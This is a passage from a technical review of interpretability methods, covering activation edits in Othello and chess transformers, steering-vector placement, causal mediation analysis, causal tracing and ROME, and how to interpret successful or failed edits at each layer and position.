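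This would be good evidence of persistence if Karvonen had edited only the position before the move. The paper doesn't specify the positions, but it describes adding the vector to the residual stream as equivalent to adding it to the bias of a layer's MLP. A bias acts at every token, so the two are equivalent only if the edit covers every position, including each new character. If it did, the later characters were edited directly and the experiment doesn't test persistence.

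Karvonen's code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, also tests only one move ahead. It samples all five moves from the same game record and checks each one against the original and the altered board, but it never adds a sampled move to the game to generate a reply.

Karvonen's skill vector worked at all stages of games up to 90 turns long, although it was computed only from turns 25 to 35. It is the average vector from those turns in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak ones. On a normal starting board, adding it raised the 8-layer model's win rate against Stockfish from 49.6% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.5%.

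The vector was present at every token, though, so the win rates don't measure how long its effect would have lasted after a single use.

In the chess model of Davis and colleagues, the probes label pieces as white or black instead of MINE or YOURS, so a piece keeps its label from move to move. The vector used to edit that piece may still need to change between tokens. A move is two tokens in this model, and the researchers trained separate probes for white's starting squares, white's destinations, black's starting squares, black's destinations and pawn promotions. Deleting the same knight at the next token would require a different probe, and they don't report how similar the five vectors for a piece are.

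One of their examples would make a good test of whether an edit persists. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to moving the e4 pawn, to capture on d5. They then edited four squares at once, moving black's pawn from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5, so that white's e4 pawn had no legal move. After the edit, the model gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The example ends with that prediction.

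Suppose white now plays d2–d4, which is legal on both boards. On the original board, black can move a pawn from d5 or e7. On the altered board, those squares are empty, and black can move a pawn from d7 or e5 instead. The unedited model puts only about 0.3% of its probability on illegal moves, so even a few percent on d7 or e5 would show that the edit had lasted for two tokens.

### Equal boards reached by different moves

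Davis and colleagues' comparison of different move sequences that lead to the same board is also relevant to whether a researcher can reuse an edit. The table shows how much higher the cosine similarity is within a group of such sequences than among sequences in general. A permutation test with 1,000 resamplings gave p < 0.001 at every layer.

| Layer | Extra similarity within a group | In standard deviations |
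|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 7.6 |

The standardised figures make the vectors appear to converge faster than they do. Between layers 3 and 7, the extra similarity nearly doubles. The rest of the fivefold rise in the standardised figures comes from a narrower spread among unrelated vectors.

The more alike the vectors are, the less a researcher needs a separate edit for each move order. In the journal version, Davis and colleagues call the residual stream path-independent.

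"Path independent" is a little strong for vectors that are only similar. The comparison group is also very broad. Two sequences that lead to the same board have the same player to move and usually about the same number of moves, while random pairs often share neither, which may explain some of the similarity. A harder test would compare each board with others from the same point in the game, or with boards that differ by one piece.

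These results suggest that a researcher can make the same edit again when the board recurs, but they don't show whether the first edit would still have an effect by then, because every vector in this test comes from an unedited run. Path independence is a reason to expect that the effect wouldn't last. The input still contains the original moves, and if the vector at a later position depends only on the board those moves produce, it will represent the original board.

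### Editing an entity where the text mentions it

In ordinary text, information about a thing is often stored in the vectors of the words that mention it, and the model can retrieve it when processing later words. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, edited such vectors in BART and T5. These models have an encoder, which computes a vector for each word of the input, and a decoder, which writes the output.

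In one experiment, the input described several beakers of coloured liquid and then gave an instruction. In one version the instruction emptied the first beaker, and in another it emptied the second. The researchers took the vectors for the second beaker's description from the version that emptied it and put them into the other version. The decoder then tended to write instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty, though neither input described that situation.

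A single edit was enough for a whole instruction because the encoder vectors are computed once and the decoder attends to them for every word it writes. The encoder also has no causal mask, so the vectors at the words that first describe a beaker can contain information about what happens to it later in the text. A causal mask prevents this in a GPT-style model, so the beaker's current state has to be represented at a later position, such as the instruction that emptied it. To edit that state, a researcher would first have to find the position that later words attend to for it.

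Othello-GPT differs from both cases because it recomputes the whole board at each new column, so there may be no single earlier cell that later columns rely on for a disc's colour.

### Steering one token, some tokens or all of them

Researchers who steer language models usually want a lasting change, such as a tone or a topic, and have tried several ways of getting it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, added a vector for a target concept at one layer of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion, then generated up to 32 tokens. For each choice of positions, they looked for the lowest strength at which most answers became incoherent:

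| Tokens edited | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The usable strengths are lower than these breaking points. The breaking points also show that a strength that is harmless at the last prompt token can ruin the answer when applied at every token.

The total amount added doesn't explain the breaking points. Editing the output involves up to 32 edits and editing the last prompt token only one, yet the model tolerates the same strength in both cases. Prompt tokens seem to be more sensitive to edits than output tokens. One possible reason is that the first few tokens of a text have an outsized influence on everything after them, and editing the whole prompt changes those first tokens too. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but editing the whole prompt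 except its first few tokens would.

The main experiments edited the model's internal state at every prompt token and at no output tokens. As the edits got stronger, the target concept appeared in more of the answers, until the answers became incoherent. So edits at prompt tokens can affect the text the model writes afterwards, even without further edits. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the edited keys and values, and how much comes from the first few output tokens setting the topic for the rest.

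*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tokens need an edit. Its main method applies the steering vector to each token independently with probability p. With p = 0.5, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language it got from steering every token. Perplexity and repetition, two signs of poor text, rose with the share of tokens steered.

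Toxicity can't fall below zero, so steering every token may have been more than the task needed, and the result doesn't establish that edits carry over to the tokens in between. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered towards fear or sadness, they needed p = 0.7 to keep over 75% of the effect. So the effect was nearly proportional to p, as one would expect if most edits mattered mainly at their own token. Also, with p = 0.5, a run of unsteered tokens is two tokens long on average, so an edit wouldn't have to persist for long to reach the next steered token.

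Their second method is a better guide to persistence. With probability p, it steers the whole window of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt, and otherwise it steers nothing. At p = 0.5 with a 32-token window, it raised the probability of fear in the Llama model about half as much as the first method did. But it also left half of the texts unsteered, which halved its average effect. If we correct for this, always steering the first 32 tokens works about as well as steering a random half of all tokens. An edit near the start can evidently have a lasting effect on tone.

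They also found that the best steering strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. This resembles the trade-off between strength and the number of edited layers in Karvonen's chess models.

### Uneven edits

An instruction in a prompt can be thought of as an edit that persists, because its words stay at a few early positions where every later token can attend to them. *Steer Like the LLM* measures how an instruction changes the vectors at later tokens. It takes an answer that a model wrote under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, runs the same answer through the model without the instruction, and subtracts one set of vectors from the other. The difference at each token is in effect the instruction's edit there.

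These differences vary a lot from token to token. In the flattery example, they are large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could go either way, but close to zero at many other tokens. So even when the information is available at every position, the model mostly uses it at only some of them.

The paper then compares a constant edit to one layer with an edit whose strength a small probe sets at each token, possibly to zero. For instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, the constant edit was nearly useless in three of four models:

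| Model | No steering | Constant strength | Strength set for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 11.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 10.7% | 54.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 6.8% | 19.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 11.4% | 13.4% | 66.1% |

Constant edits worked much better for personality traits than for section breaks, which makes sense because a trait affects a whole answer, while a section break belongs at only a few places in it. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, constant edits reached a trait score of 79.3, against 91.1 for variable edits at the same level of coherence. The difference disappeared when the edits covered all layers (98.9 against 98.6), possibly because later layers can redistribute a constant edit to the tokens where it belongs. After a constant edit at layer 16, the changes at layer 26 had begun to resemble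 the uneven pattern produced by an instruction.

Editing the question as well as the answer made little difference to the trait scores. If every answer token already gets an edit, any effect that carries over from editing the question can add little.

### When to make the edit again

For a single prediction, the edit doesn't need to persist, so editing the newest position can be enough. One edit can also be enough for a longer output if the model uses the edited vector to produce every later token, as the decoder does in the beaker experiment. For a tone or topic, a single edit near the start may be enough, since the text already written helps maintain it. If the tone or topic fades, the same vector can be added at more tokens, at a lower strength.

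A fact that changes during the sequence may need repeated edits. An Othello disc needs a new edit after each move, with the target board and labels updated, unless the test described above shows that the old edit survives. A chess piece may also need a vector from a different probe, even if it hasn't moved. In both games, the researcher's program has to work out the altered board after every move, so a long run of correct predictions wouldn't show that the model can update the altered board by itself.

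## Causal mediation analysis as a guide to layer and position

The board-game researchers tried an edit at every layer, which takes little compute in a model with 8 layers and an obvious position to edit. But a language model has dozens of layers, and the information behind an answer may be at any word of the prompt. Researchers have therefore tried, mainly through causal mediation analysis, to map where a model carries a piece of information before deciding where to change it.

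### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that does not. For example, a drug may affect a disease directly but also give patients headaches. If they take aspirin for the headaches and it also affects the disease, the aspirin is a mediator. In a transformer, the cause is a change to the prompt, the outcome is the prediction, and the mediator can be a cell (the internal state at one layer and token position).

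Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". A researcher also runs a corrupted version of the prompt, in which the model can't identify the subject. The vector in the cell can come from either run, which gives four combinations. The numbers here are invented:

| Prompt | Source of the cell's vector | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean run | 60% |
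| corrupted | corrupted run | 10% |
| corrupted | clean run | 25% |
| clean | corrupted run | 40% |

Write Y(prompt, cell) for the probability in each row. Then:

total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 60 − 10 = 50 points

indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 25 − 10 = 15 points

direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 40 − 10 = 30 points

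The cell mediates 15 of the 50 points, and 30 reach the prediction through other columns. The remaining 5 come from an interaction that appears only when both the cell and the rest of the model are clean. Corrupting the cell in a clean run would also measure the indirect effect, but the loss would be 60 − 40 = 20 points rather than 15 because it includes the interaction.

The interaction can be much larger in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Restoring one attention head in a corrupted run raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29. The two methods can therefore rank components quite differently. Their rank correlation was 0.996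 on a task where the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, but 0.10 on a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply this analysis to language models, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". For this prompt the ratio is 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, which is about 93.

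They used two kinds of mediator, attention heads and single neurons (single numbers in a vector) at the profession word. To test a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". They did this for 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. To test a head, they used longer sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people, and replaced the head's attention weights with those from the same sentence with the other pronoun.

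A small share of the components accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding or the first layer. The neuron result partly follows from the test's design, because the prompts differ only in the profession word. Replacing that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the word, so it must reproduce the total effect.

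The effects of single neurons did not predict their joint effect well. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which is a ratio of probabilities. The ratio grows exponentially with the model's scores, so the effects of small changes in the same direction multiply instead of adding. For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect.

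For the heads, direct and indirect effects also added up to nearly the total effect, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute to the small change in the prompt. But they found a rank correlation of only 0.603 between the two ways of measuring a head's effect on gender bias, so the ranking of components can depend on the method even when direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total.

### Causal tracing of facts

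Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to whole cells and to facts. They named their procedure causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store the vector in every cell.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings.
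3. Run it a third time with the noise, but put the stored vector back in one cell and let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and repeat for every layer and token to get a map.

Activation patching restores one vector to its original value, and the probability recovered is the indirect effect of that layer and position. Meng and colleagues averaged the maps of these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 points.

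The maps have two bright regions. One, the early site, is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. It peaks at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring a single cell recovers 8.7 points, almost half the total effect. However, the appendix gives a recovered probability of 15.0% there, which would be only about 6.5 points. Choosing the best layer for each fact raises the probability to 19.5%.

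The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the top layers. Restoring the last vector there necessarily recovers the full probability. Meng and colleagues found this site unsurprising but considered the early site a discovery.

Together, the two sites suggest that the model gathers facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the relevant ones to the end of the prompt. After the attention heads have copied them, restoring the subject's hidden states has little effect. The early site also shows that a change at one token can affect a prediction several tokens later.

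Sometimes an earlier subject token matters more than the last one. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive vectors were at "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player they were at "Windows". A researcher who always edited the last subject token, where the average effect is strongest, would miss these cases.

To test whether the MLP or attention parts of a layer were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the hidden state at one layer of the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring low layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. Holding the attention outputs instead made no such difference. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, using the name that the lower layers have assembled.

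### Restoring a window of layers

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers recovered 6.6 percentage points of probability, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last prompt token, attention mattered more, and restoring a window around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

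Whole cells didn't need a window of layers, because the vector after layer 15 includes the output of every layer below, while an MLP output is only one layer's contribution. The large effect at layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that layer 15 itself produces most of that effect.

A window and a repeated edit both change several successive layers in one run, but a window of MLP outputs replaces only what the MLPs add to the running sum, while a repeated edit changes the sum itself. Windows also locate effects less precisely. The MLP window with the strongest effect is centred on layer 17 but covers layers 13 to 22, so the peak reflects all ten layers together rather than layer 17 alone.

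Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much restoring neighbouring layers together adds to their separate effects. They restored the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those sums. The peaks should be equal if the layers acted independently.

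Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than restoring single layers. The window may keep corrupted information out of the token's column for longer, or several layers may together do something that none does alone. They recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. The same uncertainty applies to repeated edits in board-game models.

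### Noise, replaced subjects and the choice of score

The type of corruption changes the map even more. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject (for example, the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum), which leaves an ordinary sentence with a different answer. On 145 pairs of facts, the peak in the middle MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. With replacement, the clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared.

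They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and found some evidence for this in the task with John and Mary. In clean runs, the heads that copy the answer give 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly, giving 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the values of the heads that normally guide the copying heads repaired the prediction when a name had been replaced, but only about half repaired it when noise had been added.

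Competition between answers may be another reason, although Zhang and Nanda don't test it. Noise removes the Eiffel Tower without putting another subject in its place, so little competes with a restored cell. After replacement, the other cells still contain information about the Colosseum, which supports "Rome". Editing is much more like replacement, because the unedited cells still contain the original fact, just as the unedited columns in Othello still contain the original moves. A map made with noise may therefore overstate the effect of editing one cell.

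The score matters for position too. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers before it turns them into probabilities. They then divided the summed effect of the last subject token by that of the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
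|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Depending on how the subject is corrupted and how the effect is measured, the last subject token is either over four times as important as the middle subject tokens or less important than they are. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject with a different one and measuring the logit difference. The original map was made by adding noise to the subject and measuring probability.

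### The maps in newer models

The broad pattern from 2022 has held up in many later language models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the early and late sites in every text-only language model it tested. LLaVA-style models, which also take images, had only the late site, apparently because they couldn't use their early MLPs to recall facts about what an image shows.

The strong effect of early MLPs in GPT-2 XL does not extend to all models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. Other GPT models and LLaMA models also showed strong effects in the early MLPs, but early attention had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. Yet holding that attention to its corrupted output hardly lowered the recovery. Choe and colleagues attribute this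 to the method not fully suppressing attention, and zeroing the outputs of five layers at a time supported their view that attention matters. Redundancy between layers could also explain the mismatch.

Training and wording can also move the peak. In *Moir* (2026), training a Qwen3 model to follow instructions moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with three phrasings. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". None of these layers is an obvious choice for an edit that should work across phrasings. Researchers still use tracing to pick a range of layers, which is safer than picking one. *Moir* selects six neighbouring layers this way, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses layers 3 to 10 of a Gemma model.

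### Does the traced layer predict the best layer to change?

Most tests of this question change the model's weights instead of editing its internal state. A weight change is permanent and affects every later prompt.

ROME, the method Meng and colleagues introduced, edits the model's internal state and then changes its weights. It first searches for a vector to replace one MLP's output at the last subject token so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. It then changes one weight matrix so that the MLP produces this vector itself whenever it processes the subject. Meng and colleagues tried this at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token, and the new fact carried over best to other phrasings at layer 18, close to the early site. They took the match as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

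Earlier work had compared averages, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, changing the weights at layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer than for facts whose effect peaks elsewhere. For 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

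Hase and colleagues also tried to predict edit success from the layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. The layer's share probably reflects mostly whether the edit was at the last layer, because ROME reached over 96% of the possible improvement at every other layer they tested. An edit at the last layer has to do badly, because no attention head remains to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt. Near-perfect scores don't fully explain the lack of a link to tracing, though, because the researchers found the same with other measures, including how well the new fact carried over to paraphrases.

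Changing five layers at once, to match the five-layer window used for tracing, didn't help either. They also tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a prompt with a noisy subject. Only the last, which copies the conditions of causal tracing, gave a clear link, and there tracing explained just 3% more of the variance than the layer alone.

The best layer also depends on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, they searched for the best layer and selected layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. Both are far from the layers they edited with ROME.

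Newer comparisons give more mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with weight changes across the layers of two models, LLaDA and Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that take speech as input. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) is the most relevant here because it makes edits, adding a vector that represents a task, such as giving a word's antonym. It compares the layers where this works best with those where activation patching recovers the answer.

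| Work | What changes | Agreement with tracing or patching |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | weights | average best layers are close together |
| Hase and colleagues | weights | almost none for individual facts |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | weights | correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA, 0.33 in Dream |
| *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* | weights | layers and words with larger effects give better results |
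| *Steerable but Not Decodable* | activations | layer ranges overlap substantially, e.g. 14–22 in Mistral |

These results are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues, since a curve averaged over many facts can peak at a good layer even if the variation between facts is useless for choosing one. But the average doesn't always help. In Dream, weight changes kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen.

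### From mediating an effect to being the cell to edit

Using a map to choose an edit involves several assumptions:

1. The cell contains information that can produce the right answer.
2. The model depends on that cell when nothing is corrupted.
3. Changing the cell will change the answer.
4. Changing another cell would work less well.

Causal tracing directly supports only the first, and only for the whole vector. An edit that adds one direction changes much less, so the gap between reading layers and editing layers seen in the board games could appear here too.

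To test whether the model depends on the cell, a researcher has to corrupt the cell in a clean run. The result can be very different from that of restoring the cell in a corrupted run, as with the attention head in GPT-2 small.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found similar redundancy between layers. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the lowest layer after which the vector for Merkel needed no more processing. To test a layer, they copied its vector into every higher layer at the same position, in effect repeating an edit to keep the vector constant. If the model still answered "German", further processing of that vector wasn't essential. In their illustration, the vector from layer 9 was enough.

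They then skipped layers below that point, filling the gaps with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often not neighbouring ones, and for most facts at least one other set of layers also worked. These alternative sets contained more layers and reached higher ones. Changing the answer therefore needn't involve the layer where a map peaks. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the results of Hase and colleagues, who had themselves proposed that a change at one layer can override what many other layers add.

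An edit to one cell also has to overcome the original fact in the unedited cells. ROME's results suggest that this is possible. If changing the weights at a single layer works at almost every depth, then the underlying edit, which replaces one MLP output at one position, probably does too. But ROME can search for any vector that works, so it has far more freedom than a method that adds a probe direction.

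That freedom also makes it hard to show that one place is better than another. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit worked clearly better on 16 heads chosen by probes than on 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of those edits were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

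Tracing is more useful for choosing a position than a layer. ROME works best on average at the last subject token, where the early site is, and Hase and colleagues accept this as a contribution of tracing, though nobody had tested it for individual facts. In the audio models, changes based on the first word of a spoken subject worked better than those based on the last, as the tracing effects predicted, while the last word was better for written subjects.

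A map can also fail to show which layers to edit. For the pairs of Othello games that differed only in the newest move, the map would be equally bright at all 8 layers of the newest column, although edits to the board failed in the top two. Tracing shows at which layers information moves from one column to another. To find out at which layers the model uses a fact within a column, a researcher still has to change that fact alone, layer by layer.

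## What a successful or failed edit shows at each layer and position

Two edits can produce the same prediction but support different conclusions. If adding a vector after layer 4 makes Othello-GPT predict the legal moves of the target board, layers 5 to 8 probably computed those moves from the new board. If adding a vector after layer 8 has the same result, there are no later layers that could have computed the moves from the new board.

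### Claims an edit might support

An edit can be evidence for four claims, listed here from weak to strong:

1. Changing the vector can change the prediction.
2. Later layers compute the prediction from the representation in the vector.
3. The model relies on this representation in ordinary runs, when nobody edits anything.
4. The model relies on nothing else.

Any edit that produces the intended result supports the weakest claim. An edit shows that later layers compute with the board only if at least one layer remains after it and the new predictions follow the rules on many different boards.

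A researcher has to remove information as well as install it to show that the model relies on the board in ordinary runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small circuit in which an attention head passes on the word "Nobel" and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, which shows that the output is sufficient. Corrupting the head, the neuron or the word embeddings in a clean run breaks the behaviour, which shows that each of them is necessary.

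Flipping a disc mainly tests sufficiency, meaning whether the edit is enough to change the model's predictions. Moves that were legal only on the original board lose their probability, but a strong enough vector could also override a pathway that the model normally uses. A removal test would replace the information about one disc with its average over many boards. The model's predictions should then become less certain only for moves that depend on that disc.

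*MetaOthello* tests the effect of removing a path from the model trained on both ordinary Othello and the variant where only the outermost two trapped discs flip. The path runs through the layer-4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5 and the layer-5 MLP, and helps determine which game's rules the model applies. Removing it lowered the probability of valid moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The model relies on the path, though only in the few cases where the two games' legal moves differ.

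The strongest claim is that the world model's state fully determines the output. In 2025, Li and colleagues called such a world model "causally complete". Testing this requires reversing the usual edit by keeping the encoded board fixed and changing everything else in the vector. Comparing two games that reach the same board by different moves isn't enough, because the legal moves depend only on the board, so any accurate model would pass.

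Baldwin's board swaps come closest to this test, because the new vector at the newest position contained only what the probe reads. After a swap in the middle layers, the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves, though the probabilities weren't perfect. So the probe captures most of what the later layers use at that position. The remaining errors may come from the other columns or from the method, since Baldwin had to use a rough rule to choose the board scores from which the new vector was built. Near the top of the network, the board alone is clearly not enough, because the vector must also contain the moves.

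### Four choices of cells

The table shows what an edit to one disc can establish in the 20-move game at four sets of cells:

| Edited cells | What success shows | What could explain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Position 20 after layer 4 | layers 5–8 compute moves from the edited board | poor direction or strength, wrong layer, or later layers restored the original board |
| Position 20 after layer 8 | the vector can push the output | no layer remains to use the board |
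| Position 20 after layers 4–8 | the edits control the output, but perhaps partly by pushing it | poor direction or strength, or a start at the wrong layer |
| Positions 1–20 after layer 4 | layers 5–8 compute moves from the edited boards | poor direction or strength, an inconsistent history, or other information in the same vectors |

None of these edits can show by itself that the model relies on the board in ordinary runs, because they only install something. A success after layer 4 alone is the clearest evidence that later layers use the board. It also means that the 76 unedited cells did not override the edit. A failure there is not very informative. Repeating the edit makes a failure more informative because the later layers have less chance to restore the original board. Editing the whole row also helps, because no unedited column could then explain the failure.

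Repeated edits can also hide differences between representations. *MetaOthello* edited boards in one game using probe directions from another, adding them after each of the eight layers. These edits worked almost as well as edits using the correct game's own directions. For ordinary Othello and the variant with disappearing discs, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, so each edit still moved the state about two-thirds as far along the correct direction as that game's own edit would have. If the edits were stronger than necessary, two-thirds may have been enough, and the result would not show that the model uses the two directions in the same way. *MetaOthello* acknowledges in a footnote that editing all eight layers may be excessive and that the edit strength was not fully tuned.

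### Separating a direct push from computation

A vector added after layer 4 stays in the running sum and reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. With δ for the added vector, the final vector becomes

x′(8) = x(8) + δ + (changes in what layers 5 to 8 add)

The δ term is the direct push, while the changes in brackets are the indirect effect, which includes any computation with the new board.

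The direct push can't produce legal moves reliably. Apart from a common rescaling by the final normalisation, adding αv after the last layer changes the score of move m by

α (uₘ · v)

where uₘ is the unembedding vector for that move. This amount is the same on every board. Suppose the edit turns D3 white and white moves next. If E3 is black and F3 is empty, white can now play F3 and trap E3. If E3 is also white, the edit gives white no such move. The vector raises or lowers F3's score equally in both cases, so it can favour moves that are often legal with a white disc on D3 but can't check whether they are legal here.

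For this reason, a direct push is unlikely to explain errors as low as 0.10 over 1,000 cases, though it could still reduce errors slightly. When a researcher erases a disc, its square sometimes becomes playable, and an EMPTY vector at the top may raise the score for playing there. This may also help explain why erasing a disc produced fewer errors than flipping one.

An edit after the last layer alone measures the direct push. In Karvonen's chess model it raised the share of legal moves by only 1.5 points, so the push was small there. For repeated edits, a researcher can separate the two effects with either of these tests:

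- Stop early. Edit after layers 4 to 6 and leave layers 7 and 8 alone. If the errors stay low, the last edits weren't necessary.
- Edit as usual, but subtract everything the edits added just before the unembedding. If the predictions still fit the target board, the layers in between did the work.

The subtraction can overshoot if later layers have already cancelled part of the edit, so running both tests is safer. The 2022 Othello experiments included neither test.

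### MetaOthello's rotation after layer 8

*MetaOthello* seems to show especially clearly how late edits differ from earlier ones. It uses a rotation to translate an ordinary game into the same game with scrambled square names. The rotation worked at every stage of the game when applied after any of layers 1 to 7, but when applied after layer 8 it worked well for the first prediction and then got worse as the game went on.

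*MetaOthello* explains this by the number of layers left after the rotation. If the rotation comes earlier, the remaining layers continue the computation in the scrambled game's terms. A rotation after layer 8 can only translate the output. That is enough near the start of a game, when the output is little more than a move name. Later in the game, the vector contains much more about the game, all of it computed in the ordinary game's terms, and according to the paper, one rotation at the end can't correct this.

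This explanation is doubtful, because translating the output should be enough at any stage, without recomputing anything. The legal squares are the same in both games, so the model's ordinary predictions are already right except for the names, and the names change in the same way at move 2 as at move 50.

The paper's second explanation is more convincing. The researchers use a single rotation for all layers, which may not suit layer 8, because its vectors have to match the unembedding. The three layers after layer 5 can correct a slightly wrong vector, but any error after layer 8 goes straight into the scores. The errors could plausibly grow during a game, as the vector has to carry more information.

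If a new rotation fitted only to layer-8 vectors worked throughout the game, the decline would be due to the shared rotation. Until someone tries this, the result is weak evidence that an edit needs later layers to work. The argument for needing later layers still holds for changing a disc, because that changes which squares are legal, not just their names.

In the successful edits at layers 1 to 7, the rotation turns the whole vector into roughly what the scrambled game would have produced, apparently at every position. These successes show that the model represents the two games in the same way up to a rotation, but they don't show which part of the vector the later layers use to find legal moves.

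### Reading a failed edit

Edits fail for several reasons, and probe readings from the layers above the edit help to tell them apart:

| Reason for failure | Probe readings above the edit | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers restored the original | return to the original | repeating the edit helps |
| The model had already used the fact | stay at the target | the same edit works at a lower layer |
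| The direction is wrong | may change as intended | the edit fails at every layer and strength |
| The model used another route | stay at the target | failures are concentrated in certain kinds of input |

The failed board edits after the last two layers of Othello-GPT fit the second row, so they are not evidence against the claim that the model uses the board.

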